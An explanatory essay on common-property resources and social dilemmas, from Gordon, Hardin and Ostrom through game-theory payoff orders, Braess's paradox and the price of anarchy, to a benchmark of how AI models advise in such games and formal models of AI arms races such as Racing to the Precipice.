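*The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) examines fisheries that anyone can enter. H. Scott Gordon, a Canadian economist, argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation in fisheries was a sign that the sea's resources yielded no economic rent. Economic rent is the surplus left after users have covered their costs, including a normal return on their labour and boats. The owner of a fertile field can collect rent by keeping others off it or charging them to use it. On a fishing ground that nobody controls, any surplus attracts more boats until the average one only just covers its costs. In the pasture model, open entry likewise pushes total use towards 12 and joint profit towards zero.

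A fishery can be in this condition even if the fish are in no danger of disappearing. The stock may settle at a lower but stable level, with many crews landing a catch that fewer crews could have landed. Better equipment doesn't solve the problem. If new gear raised the 12 in the formula to 14, the best possible joint profit would rise from 36 to 49, but with unlimited entry the actual profit would still be zero, because more boats would come.

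According to Wikipedia's article on H. Scott Gordon, the paper began the modern economics of common-pool resources. It also inspired three of Gordon's younger colleagues at Indiana University, including the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who became the best-known critic of Hardin's conclusions.

### Hardin's herdsman

Hardin asked what a herdsman gains by adding one more animal to an open pasture. The herdsman keeps all the proceeds from its sale, which Hardin set at nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the harm from overgrazing, so his part is only a fraction of −1. The sum is positive, so he adds the animal, and then another. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all", since every herdsman reasons this way.

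These numbers don't quite support the conclusion. If an animal gains its owner 1 point and does 1 point of damage in total, the group breaks even, and it loses only if the damage is greater than the gain. Suppose that ten herdsmen share the pasture equally and each new animal does 3 points of damage. Its owner bears 0.3 of this and gains 0.7 overall, while the group loses 2. With n herdsmen, adding an animal benefits its owner as long as the damage is less than n times the gain, so owners in a larger group can benefit from adding more destructive animals.

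Hardin also wrote that each herdsman must increase his herd "without limit", but that doesn't follow. In the pasture model, five users stop at a total of 10 animals because each animal earns less as the total grows. The Land also objects, on practical grounds, that a farmer who overstocks a worn-out pasture would earn more by putting the money elsewhere, and that before industrial farming only a few wealthy farmers could feed a large herd through the winter. Self-interest is enough to explain overuse, but whether overuse ends in ruin depends on how the resource recovers.

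### When the stock has to regrow

In the pasture model every season is the same as the last. Suppose instead that a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, that whatever is left after each month's fishing doubles before the next month, and that the lake can't hold more than 100. (Researchers have tested AI agents on a simulated fishery with similar rules.) If five crews take 10 tonnes each, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and the crews can go on like this for ever. If they take 12 each, they empty the lake in the third month:

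| Month | Stock before fishing | Catch | Stock after fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

If the crews share the last 40 tonnes equally, each catches 32 tonnes in total. Crews that kept to 10 tonnes a month would have caught 30 tonnes each by then, and a month later they would be permanently ahead. Even if only one crew takes 12 tonnes a month and the others stay at 10, the lake is empty in the fifth month.

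A catch that was safe in the first month may also stop being safe. After one month of overfishing, the lake holds 80 tonnes. If the crews then return to catching 10 tonnes each, they empty it in the fourth month. To restore the stock by the following month, they would have to cut their catch to 6 tonnes each, giving up 4 tonnes apiece to make up for the extra 2 they took. If they overfish for another month instead, the stock falls to 40 tonnes, and restoring it takes a month without fishing followed by a month at 6 tonnes each. Once the lake is empty, restraint can't restore the stock. Hardin argued similarly that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system at the time. A plainsman who killed a bison for its tongue did little harm when the herds were vast, but would do serious harm with only a few thousand left.

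Depletion also changes repeated play. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can punish a defector for a few rounds and then resume cooperation with the same payoffs as before. Crews who punish an overfisher by overfishing may have nothing left to cooperate over. But the prospect of an empty lake gives crews a reason to hold back even without threats of punishment. If four crews always take 10 tonnes and fish first, the fifth can either take 10 a month forever, which is worth 10/(1 − δ) at a discount factor of δ, or take the remaining 60 at once and have nothing afterwards. Holding back is at least as good if δ is 5/6 (about 0.83) or more. If n crews share the sustainable 50 tonnes equally, the threshold is n/(n + 1), which is 0.98 for fifty crews. It is 0.5 for a sole owner, so private ownership makes restraint easier, but a sufficiently impatient owner would still empty the lake.

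This calculation assumes that the other crews hold back. If the others are all going to take as much as they can, any fish that one crew leaves will go to somebody else, so its best reply is to do the same. In a passage in Liberty Fund's *William Paley on the tragedy of the commons (1785)*, the philosopher William Paley observed that if the earth's produce belonged to everyone, lambs would never grow up to be sheep, because the first person to meet one would rather take it as a lamb than leave it for someone else. Patient crews on the lake therefore have at least two equilibria, one in which all hold back and one in which all take as much as they can. They may need only assurance about each other, while impatient crews, or very many crews, have a harder problem.

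The difference between overuse and depletion may also explain why historians disagree about who first recognized the tragedy of the commons. Stuart Banner, a legal historian, finds that people knew for centuries before Hardin that users of a common resource would overuse it. Wolloch (2018), in *Before the Tragedy of the Commons*, examines the narrower idea that population pressure can permanently deplete irreplaceable resources, and concludes that, by and large, nobody before Lloyd had an exact concept of it.

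### Mutual coercion

Hardin thought the population problem had no technical solution, meaning one that requires a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences and little or none in people's values. He also rejected appeals to conscience. If only some people respond to a call for smaller families, those who don't will produce a larger share of the next generation and pass on their attitude by inheritance or upbringing. Someone asked to hold back also receives two messages, that people will openly condemn him as irresponsible if he refuses and that they will secretly think him a simpleton if he agrees.

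Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". He had in mind ordinary measures such as taxes, parking meters and laws against robbing banks. He thought private property would work for land and other things that people can fence. Nobody can fence the air or a river, so for those he wanted laws, or taxes that make it cheaper for a polluter to treat waste than to discharge it.

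The five-user pasture shows how such a tax works. At the optimal total of 6 animals, each user owns 1.2 and the other four own 4.8, so an additional animal does 4.8 points of damage to people other than its owner. A fee of 4.8 per animal makes each owner take that damage into account, and total use falls from 10 to 6. After paying the fee, each user earns only 1.44, compared with 4 before, so the gain is all in the 28.8 points of revenue. Each user ends up with 7.2 if the collector returns this revenue in equal fixed sums, but is worse off than before the fee if the collector keeps it.

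Private ownership raises the same question. If one of the five becomes the sole owner, total use falls to 6 and the owner earns 36, while the other four drop from 4 each to nothing. The owner could pay them 4 each and still have 20, but may not have to. The Land describes how English landowners enclosed common fields and pastures over several centuries. Defenders of enclosure said it made farming more productive, opponents said it took away the livelihoods of the poor, and both could be right. Hardin openly accepted unfairness, writing that "Injustice is preferable to total ruin", but that comparison matters only if ruin is the alternative.

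Hardin's critics object to his remedy for opposite reasons. Karpoff (2021) calls the essay conceptually flawed, objects to its emphasis on coercive policies, and contrasts it with earlier work on property rights, including Gordon's. The Land blames Hardin for giving free-market economists a case for privatisation. Both can cite passages in the essay, but its main conclusion was that people must give up the freedom to decide how many children to have, not that the commons should be privatised or regulated.

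Population growth was Hardin's weakest application of the model. He reasoned that a welfare state spreads the cost of children over everybody, so parents would have too many (an argument that some writers now make about AI systems that can be copied). He noted in 1968 that no prosperous population had held its growth at zero for any length of time. Since then birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries, and Japan's population has been shrinking for more than a decade without any law limiting family size. Parents' payoffs differ from the herdsman's because, even with a welfare state, parents bear much of the burden of a child in money, time and lost earnings, and many want few children anyway.

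### Open access and common property

Quiggin (2004), in *Fallacy of the Commons*, calls Hardin's account, as history, "a load of tripe", objecting that most English commons were not open to all. The Land, which openly sides with the commoners, quotes the historian Arthur McEvoy, who says that farmers met at the manor court twice a year to plan the coming months and punish those who had taken more than their share. McEvoy remarked that the farmers on Hardin's pasture "do not seem to talk to one another". Many villages also set a stint, a limit on how many animals each household could graze. Paley's example of waste was the grass of an "unstinted pasture", one without this limit. Even The Land accepts that people sometimes overused poorly regulated commons, but it finds no evidence that this was inevitable.

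Ostrom turned this historical complaint into a general theory in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, and her work on the subject won her a share of the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics. She starts by distinguishing a resource from the rules for using it. Under open access, anyone may use the resource without limit. Under common property, a definite group holds the resource, can exclude outsiders and limits its own members' use. The same lake could be under either arrangement, or belong to a state or a private owner. Lloyd's cattle, Hardin's herdsman and Gordon's fishery are all examples of open access, although Gordon's title uses the term "common-property". Conclusions drawn from these examples may not apply to a village that governs its pasture.

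She also objected to how people used the models. Prisoners in separate cells can't talk or change the rules, but villagers who share a pasture can do both. Treating the villagers as prisoners assumes that they can't solve the problem themselves, which leaves only remedies imposed by outsiders, such as state control or private property.

She pointed out that outsiders may know too little to do it well. In one of her examples, two herders earn 10 each if both limit their herds and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. If the state fines every overgrazer 2 points and nobody else, restraint is the dominant strategy. But suppose its inspectors are right only 70 percent of the time, so that they fine 70 percent of those who overgraze and 30 percent of those who don't. The expected fine is then 1.4 for overgrazing and 0.6 for restraint. The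 difference of 0.8 is less than the 1 point that a herder gains by overgrazing, so both still overgraze and also pay fines. With a fine of this size, the inspectors have to be right more than 75 percent of the time. Herders who see each other's animals every day may achieve that more easily and cheaply than a state official.

### Rules that lasted

Most of Ostrom's evidence comes from case studies, many of them based on other researchers' fieldwork. In the Swiss village of Törbel, families owned their own gardens, vineyards and grain fields but shared the high summer pastures. A rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows up the mountain than they could feed through the winter. Cows are easy to count, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. Farmers around Valencia in Spain have taken turns drawing water from irrigation canals for centuries, and a court they elect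 meets every Thursday to settle disputes.

Such arrangements can also be recent. In the 1970s, the roughly one hundred fishers of Alanya, Turkey, were fighting over the best spots. After some years of trial and error, they listed the licensed fishers and a set of fishing spots far enough apart that their nets wouldn't interfere with each other. Every September they draw lots for starting spots, and each day everyone moves along by one, so all get the same chance at the best spots. Cheating is hard because whoever is entitled to a good spot that day will be there to defend it.

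Ostrom studied failures as well, including two other Turkish fisheries where the users hadn't managed to agree on rules. By comparing the cases, she arrived at eight design principles, features that the long-lasting arrangements shared and the failures mostly lacked:

1. The resource has clear boundaries, and everyone knows who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users may take is in proportion to what they contribute.
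3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check the resource and the users' behaviour, and they are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and increase with the seriousness and number of the offences.
6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments respect the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, users organise in layers, with small groups inside larger ones.

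Several of these address weaknesses of the repeated games. Penalties fall only on the defector, and starting with small ones keeps an honest mistake from setting off a feud. Monitoring addresses the difficulty the patient crews on the lake faced, by reassuring people who would hold back if they knew that others were doing so. Because monitoring is work that benefits everyone, it also creates another social dilemma, which Törbel and Alanya solved by giving whoever did the monitoring something to gain from it.

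Ostrom and her Indiana colleagues Roy Gardner and James Walker also studied the problem in the laboratory. Groups that shared a simulated resource and made their choices without talking overused it badly. Talking helped a great deal even though no promise was binding, probably because many people will hold back if they expect others to. Groups that could both talk and choose their own system of fines came close to the best possible result.

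Hardin eventually conceded the central point. According to The Land, he wrote in the early 1990s that he should have called his essay "The Tragedy of the Unmanaged Commons", and that he and Lloyd had clearly been discussing resources that nobody managed. Fairlie replies that this hadn't been clear at all, and that the ruin was never remorseless if management can prevent it. He has a point, since the essay treats the commons as a system that growing populations must abandon. But the two sides are closer than the quarrel suggests. Törbel's limit on cows fits any ordinary reading of Hardin's phrase "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Hardin had missed that the people affected might set up this coercion themselves, without a state to impose it and without dividing the land.

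### Larger commons

Ostrom chose her cases deliberately, and they don't cover every kind of commons. The resources were renewable and lay within one country, and between 50 and 15,000 people depended on each. Users could seriously harm each other, but not outsiders. The long-lasting systems had survived for at least a century, some for many centuries, so she was mainly studying successes. The principles describe what these systems have in common, which doesn't prove that a new group would succeed by copying them. They also don't explain how users who distrust each other would agree on a rule in the first place.

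Some of the principles are also hard to apply on a larger scale. No one can draw a boundary around the atmosphere and exclude those who won't follow the rules. States that share an ocean have no government above them to recognise their agreement or enforce it. Monitors can't count the emissions of a distant country as easily as cows on a mountain path. The people who suffer the damage may live far from those who cause it, or may not have been born yet.

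Ostrom and four co-authors discussed these difficulties in a 1999 Science article, *Revisiting the Commons*. They expected lessons from local commons to be useful, especially the advice to build larger institutions out of smaller ones, but didn't claim that local results would simply carry over. Villagers can often bind a minority that disagrees, while a treaty binds only the states that sign it, so a government can hold out for better terms. Faster change also left less time to learn by trial and error. The fishers of Alanya had about ten years to adjust their rules, and if they had failed, there were other fisheries to learn from. *Revisiting the Commons* warns that there is only one globe to experiment on, and that people who ruin a global resource can't move elsewhere.

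## Other inefficient equilibria and how to tell them apart

The patient crews on the lake weren't in a prisoner's dilemma, because a crew that was sure the others would hold back would have had no reason to overfish. Writers often use the name for any situation in which everyone would do better if all held back, but a remedy that works for the crews can fail completely in a real prisoner's dilemma.

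### Four orders of the same payoffs

Game theorists tell these situations apart by how four payoffs rank: T for defecting alone, R for joint restraint, P for joint defection and S for restraint alone. The numbers below are invented, and the last column leaves out equilibria in which players choose at random.

| Game | Order | T | R | P | S | In equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both defect |
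| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Both hold back, or both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | One defects, the other holds back |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Both defect |

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of written scenarios for testing AI models, includes an AI example of the prisoner's dilemma. A defence minister and a rival state can each limit weapons that kill without human confirmation, or rush to deploy them. If only one side rushes, it gains military dominance and the other gets its worst outcome, but if both rush, the arms race leaves both states worse off than a joint limit would.

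The stag hunt is named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them could leave to catch a hare alone. Two AI developers would be in this position if a shared early-warning system for dangerous behaviour in their models were useful only if both reported their own incidents. Reporting alone would embarrass a developer without any benefit, but a developer that stayed out would gain nothing from the other's reports.

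In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Two states would be playing it if each could hand control of its missiles to an AI system. Each would like to be the only one to do so, because its threats would become more frightening. But if both did, an accidental war would be so likely that each state would rather be the only one to back down.

In deadlock, both players prefer joint defection to joint restraint. Two software companies, for example, may each prefer that both let AI write their code rather than that neither does. That equilibrium is Pareto-efficient for the two companies. Programmers who lose their jobs may have a strong complaint, but it isn't that the companies failed to coordinate. A single round of the race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is also a deadlock, but the risk that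 builds up over the rounds makes the whole race a social dilemma.

### Two questions, and sometimes a third

A player can separate most of these games by asking two questions. Would I defect if I knew the others would hold back? And do I prefer restraint by all to defection by all? The first compares T with R, and the second compares R with P. A player in a prisoner's dilemma answers yes to both. In a stag hunt the answers are no and yes, and in deadlock they are yes and no. (Two noes usually mean that someone has attached the word "defect" to the action that would benefit everyone.)

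Players of chicken also answer yes to both questions, so telling chicken from a prisoner's dilemma takes a third: would I still hold back if I knew the others would defect? This compares S with P. The answer is no in a prisoner's dilemma and yes in chicken, where joint defection is the worst outcome. If players in an apparent stag hunt also answer yes, they would hold back whatever the others did, and they have no problem to solve.

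The questions work best when players ask them about themselves. Outsiders can't rely on statements like Anthropic's that it would slow down if others did, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain by persuading its rivals that it would. Outsiders have to infer the answers, and they disagree about the AI race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is the dominant strategy, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models a race to superintelligence as a stag hunt.

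Two players may also have different kinds of payoffs, and one player with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma is enough to make both defect. If A has those payoffs and B has the payoffs of a stag hunt, A defects whatever B does, and B's best response is to defect as well.

### When reassurance is enough

With the stag hunt's numbers from the table, and restraint and racing as the two choices, the game looks like this:

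| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Racing gives A 3 whatever B does. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back gives A 4p on average, so it is better than racing only if p is more than 75 percent. If A thinks B is equally likely to race or hold back, A expects 2 from restraint and 3 from racing, and so races. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called joint racing the risk-dominant equilibrium of such a game and joint restraint the payoff-dominant one.

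The standard is harder to meet in a larger group. Suppose restraint is beneficial only if everyone joins in, and each of the others does so independently with the same probability. For restraint to be the better choice, that probability has to be above 93 percent in a group of five and above about 97 percent in a group of ten.

Suspicion alone can therefore prevent cooperation in a stag hunt. Suppose A and B both have the payoffs above, but each thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and will race regardless. Neither can then be more than 70 percent sure that the other will hold back, so both race, although both would have held back if they had known each other's payoffs. If the suspicion falls to 20 percent, holding back becomes possible, but each must still be about 94 percent sure that a rival with stag hunt payoffs will hold back.

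Reassurance can solve this problem because each player wants to hold back once they are confident that the other will. Inspectors could be enough even if they can only report what they see and have no power to punish. Even a promise is fairly credible here, because a player who intends to race gets 3 whatever the other does and so gains nothing by deceiving them. If racing against a restrained rival gave 3.5, a player could gain from deception, and promises would be less credible. Reducing the harm to a player who holds back alone also helps. If a developer that found itself alone could quickly resume racing and get 2 instead of 0, it would need to be only 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back.

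In a prisoner's dilemma, assuring A that B will cooperate slightly strengthens A's incentive to defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, A gains 1 point by defecting if B defects and 2 points if B cooperates. A needs a reason to cooperate in return, which has to come from a penalty, future rounds or a change in what A wants.

### Who gives way

Reassurance is more dangerous in chicken, because a player who is sure the other will swerve should drive straight. In the two equilibria in the table, one player drives straight and the other swerves. Both equilibria are Pareto-efficient, but the player who drives straight gets 4 and the other gets 1, so each wants to be the one who doesn't swerve.

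The inefficient equilibrium is the one in which both choose at random. If B gives way half the time, A averages 2 by going ahead (half of 4) and 2 by giving way (half of 3 plus half of 1), so A has no reason not to choose at random too. When both do this, they crash a quarter of the time and average 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both gave way.

A player can win at chicken by making it impossible for themselves to back down, for example by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. A state makes the same kind of commitment when it lets an AI system retaliate automatically. The commitment works only if the rival notices it in time and hasn't already made one.

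### A shortcut that slows everyone down

In all these games the players' options are fixed. Adding an option can create a dilemma where there was none, as the mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968 while working on traffic. *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012) explains how drivers who each choose the fastest route can slow one another down.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel to the same town every morning by one of two routes. The northern route starts on a narrow road, which takes N/100 minutes when N drivers use it, and continues on a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the reverse order. In equilibrium, 2,000 drivers take each route, and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

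The city then opens a very fast shortcut from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one, so that drivers can use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. The first driver to try it arrives in about 40 minutes, and others follow. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, less than the 45 on a wide road, so the shortcut is the best choice whatever the others do. Eventually everyone takes it, and every trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who returned to one of the old routes would need 85.

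The shortcut has turned the drivers' choice into a prisoner's dilemma with 4,000 players, all of whom would save 15 minutes a day if the city closed the shortcut. Something similar may have happened in Seoul, where traffic sped up after the city removed an expressway. But some people respond to a closed road by giving up the trip, which can also speed up traffic, so the evidence from such closures is hard to interpret.

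For AI developers, using their own systems to build the next ones may be a shortcut of this kind. If each developer does better by taking it whatever its rivals do, but AI becomes much harder to control when they all take it, they could all end up worse off than before the shortcut existed.

The price of anarchy measures the damage in cases like this. It is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that a planner could achieve for the whole group. With the shortcut open, a planner would send 500 drivers through it and 1,750 along each of the old routes, for an average of 64.7 minutes. The price of anarchy is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. (Those 500 would need only 45 minutes and everyone else 67.5, so the drivers might have to take turns, as the fishers of Alanya did.)

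On any road network where travel times rise linearly with traffic, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3. For the pasture in the previous section, no fixed limit holds however many users there are. When players share a benefit instead of a cost, the price of anarchy is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. For the pasture, this is 36/20 = 1.8 with five users and more than 25 with a hundred.

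The price of stability is the best possible total payoff divided by the total in the best equilibrium. If the payoffs are dollars, the stag hunt has a price of anarchy of 8/6, or 1.33, and a price of stability of 1, so the players lose nothing if they settle on the best equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both ratios are 3. These calculations add up different people's payoffs, so they make sense for minutes or money but not for numbers that only rank outcomes.

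### How AI models play these games

Cobben and colleagues built their scenarios to find out what AI models would recommend in such games when the stakes are high. They started from the 1,612 usable entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to pick out the 604 risks that involve several parties whose choices affect each other. GPT-5.1 matched each risk to three games on average and wrote a story for every match, from both players' points of view and without game-theory vocabulary. It then graded the stories for realism and for fit with the intended game, and the researchers kept 1,535 of the 1,816. Two team members sorted 30 of them by game without seeing the payoffs, and agreed with each other on 26.

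In one of the dilemmas, the chief strategist of a dominant AI company decides whether to phase in automation with guarantees for human workers or automate their jobs as fast as possible, while its only serious rival faces the same choice.

The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and several open-weight models. Each model chose separately for both players. The two choices gave the players the highest possible total payoff, which the researchers counted as a success, in 61 percent of cases.

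| Game | Stories | Average success (%) | Lowest model (%) | Highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47 | 2 | 98 |
| Chicken | 379 | 77 | 36 | 92 |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57 | 20 | 85 |
| Coordination | 180 | 80 | 50 | 92 |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47 | 23 | 68 |
| No conflict | 28 | 100 | 96 | 100 |

In coordination games, the players want to match each other's choice, as drivers do when choosing a side of the road. In the battle of the sexes they also want to match, but each prefers a different option, and in the no-conflict games the same choice is best for everyone. The researchers left out deadlock, so in every prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and game of chicken they tested, both players prefer joint restraint to joint defection.

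Game theory gives players more reason to hold back in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, and some models behaved accordingly. Gemini 3 Flash reached joint restraint in 85 percent of the stag hunts and 18 percent of the dilemmas. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, reaching it in 31 percent of the stag hunts and 59 percent of the dilemmas.

The results depended heavily on how the games were presented. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories about the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the success rate fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and showed the dilemmas only as tables of payoffs, both players defected in 91 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated on both sides in 98 percent of the dilemma stories but in none of the bare tables. Its success in stag hunts rose from 70 to 90 percent without the stories, so it could evidently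 tell the two games apart.

A likely explanation is that the stories include people whom the payoffs leave out. The strategist who automates everything puts huge numbers of people out of work, and a model that gives weight to those people is playing a different game from the dilemma GPT-5.1 wrote. A high score on the dilemmas may therefore reflect a model's concern for others more than skill at escaping dilemmas, and that concern can be exploited. When Cobben and colleagues combined Opus 4.5's choices in the dilemmas with those of the other 14 models, its success rate fell by 44 points because it cooperated even when other models defected.

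The researchers also tried five changes to the stories on six of the models. The largest improvement, from 62 percent to about 93, came from a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each player. But the mediator recommended the cooperative action and praised it, so a model only had to follow the advice. Contracts improved results by only 3 points overall. The researchers told each player that the other side had bound itself to cooperate, but left that player free to choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, this gives the player no reason to cooperate, and in chicken it gives the player a reason not to swerve. Crashes in chicken rose from 6 to 38 percent with these contracts, and to 26 percent when the other side only sent a message that it would swerve.

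Cobben and colleagues acknowledge that their games have only two players, in equal positions, who choose once and know each other's payoffs. The models also act as advisers and bear none of the consequences. They might give quite different advice if the games were repeated, because a reputation for restraint would then have value.

The number of stories for each game is also weak evidence of how common the game is in real life. GPT-5.1 had instructions to be generous in matching risks to games, so the same risk could become a prisoner's dilemma in one story and a stag hunt in another, depending on the payoffs it gave the players. It then rejected about a third of its own stag hunts but only 2 percent of its dilemmas. In each story the narrator explains how both sides rank the outcomes, while real developers have to infer their rivals' rankings from statements the rivals have reasons to slant.

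## AI development as an arms race

A government may buy weapons only because it fears its neighbour, but the neighbour sees the weapons and has to guess at the motive. If the neighbour arms in turn, both have spent money and neither is safer. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. It can arise even between states that want nothing from each other.

### What makes the dilemma severe

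Robert Jervis, a scholar of international relations, asked in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) why this kind of fear leads to war at some times and causes little trouble at others. He described the security dilemma with both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, and argued that its severity depends mainly on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones.

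An example shows why the first condition matters. Suppose an attacker needs m times the defender's forces to win, so a state is safe if its rival has less than m times its own forces. If m is 3, states A and B are both safe with equal armies, and A stays safe even if B doubles its army. If m is 0.8, attack has the advantage, and no pair of armies makes both states safe. With 10 units each, either could defeat the other, so each has a reason to strike first. If B stays at 10, A needs more than 12.5 units to be safe, which leaves B more exposed than before.

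Governments' beliefs about m can matter as much as its true value. In 1914 European leaders thought attack had the advantage and hurried to mobilise. Trench warfare soon showed this was wrong, but the war had already begun.

The second condition concerns what a state reveals when it arms. A fortress can't march on a foreign capital, so a state that builds fortresses shows that it means to stay at home. Tanks can defend a border or cross it. The two conditions combine as follows:

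| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States can't tell the arms apart | The worst case: arming for safety looks like preparing to attack, and waiting is risky | A mild dilemma: each state can make itself safe without endangering the other |
| States can tell the arms apart | No dilemma, and an aggressor's preparations give warning, but aggression may still succeed | The safest case |

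### Where AI falls

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies this tradition to the rivalry between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues find that analysts disagree about the first condition. Some expect advanced AI to help attackers, for example by inventing biological weapons or by locating the submarines and mobile launchers that a nuclear deterrent depends on. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods, even ones directed by a superintelligent system. Others think spies would soon erase any lead. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis, much as in 1914.

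The second condition is easier to judge, but the answer is discouraging. Inspectors can count planes and missiles, but they can't count AI capability, and tests of it are imprecise. It is also hard to see from outside how a system is being used. A government that wants AI to find and repair flaws in its own networks needs much the same system as one that wants to break into other people's. AI therefore belongs in the top row of the table, though it is unclear in which column. Several writers recommend steering development towards forms that favour defenders, which would move AI to the right, but Rendall and colleagues say more research is needed on whether and how anyone could do this.

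The dilemma can start before anyone is racing, because motives are hard to read. President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins, and many Americans assume that China thinks the same. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in China's public statements and behaviour. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed the chip maker Nvidia to ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They worry that the story could come true if China feels compelled to respond to it. This resembles the stag hunt in which two players who would both hold back end up racing because each suspects the other. Public behaviour is only modest evidence, though, because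 a state racing in secret would also talk calmly in public, and the second condition implies that outsiders would struggle to notice the race.

The analogy with weapons is imperfect because AI, unlike a tank, could choose its own targets. In past arms races, the dangers were that a rival would pull ahead and that the rivalry would end in war. Rendall and colleagues add a third danger, that people could lose control of superintelligent AI altogether, whichever country built it. Racing makes this more likely because building such a system carelessly is faster than building it safely.

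### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, all associated with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, formally modelled this trade-off between speed and safety in *Racing to the Precipice*. The paper, circulated in 2013 and published in 2016, is the usual starting point for mathematical work on AI races.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability x is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the safety levels the other teams chose.

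A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and every team chooses full safety. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" expressed about this much enmity. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, fear that officials who think this way would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

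Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own, and that all choose the same s. If one team raises its safety by a small amount d, it benefits only if it wins, which has probability 1/n, so the expected benefit is d/n. Its chance of winning falls by about d/μ. Each win that it loses costs it es, the difference between a success of its own (worth s on average) and a rival's (worth s(1 − e)). The expected cost is therefore des/μ. In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, which gives

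s = μ/(ne),

or full safety if this is more than 1. Doubling the number of teams halves the winner's safety, and so does doubling the enmity. A larger μ makes the race safer, because when ability matters more, a mediocre team gains less by cutting corners.

The level of safety also depends on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, x, its equilibrium safety is x/(1 + e(n − 1)). If all the capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If the leader chose any more safety than that, the second team would prefer to cut its own precautions and overtake. The table gives the overall chance of disaster from these formulas when μ is 1.

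| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity raise the danger in every column. But if teams know only their own capabilities and enmity (e) is below 1/7, going from two teams to three slightly lowers the risk, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and can take more safety precautions while still competing.

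Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised by the effect of information, and concluded that the danger grows the more teams know about each other and about themselves. The first part of the table supports this, since ignorance is always safest. A team that knows its rival is close behind has almost no room for safety, while a team that knows nothing has to allow for the chance that it is well ahead. But at an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge. The result also concerns only knowledge of capabilities. It gives no reason to keep safety precautions secret, because teams in the model can't observe a rival's precautions and respond to them.

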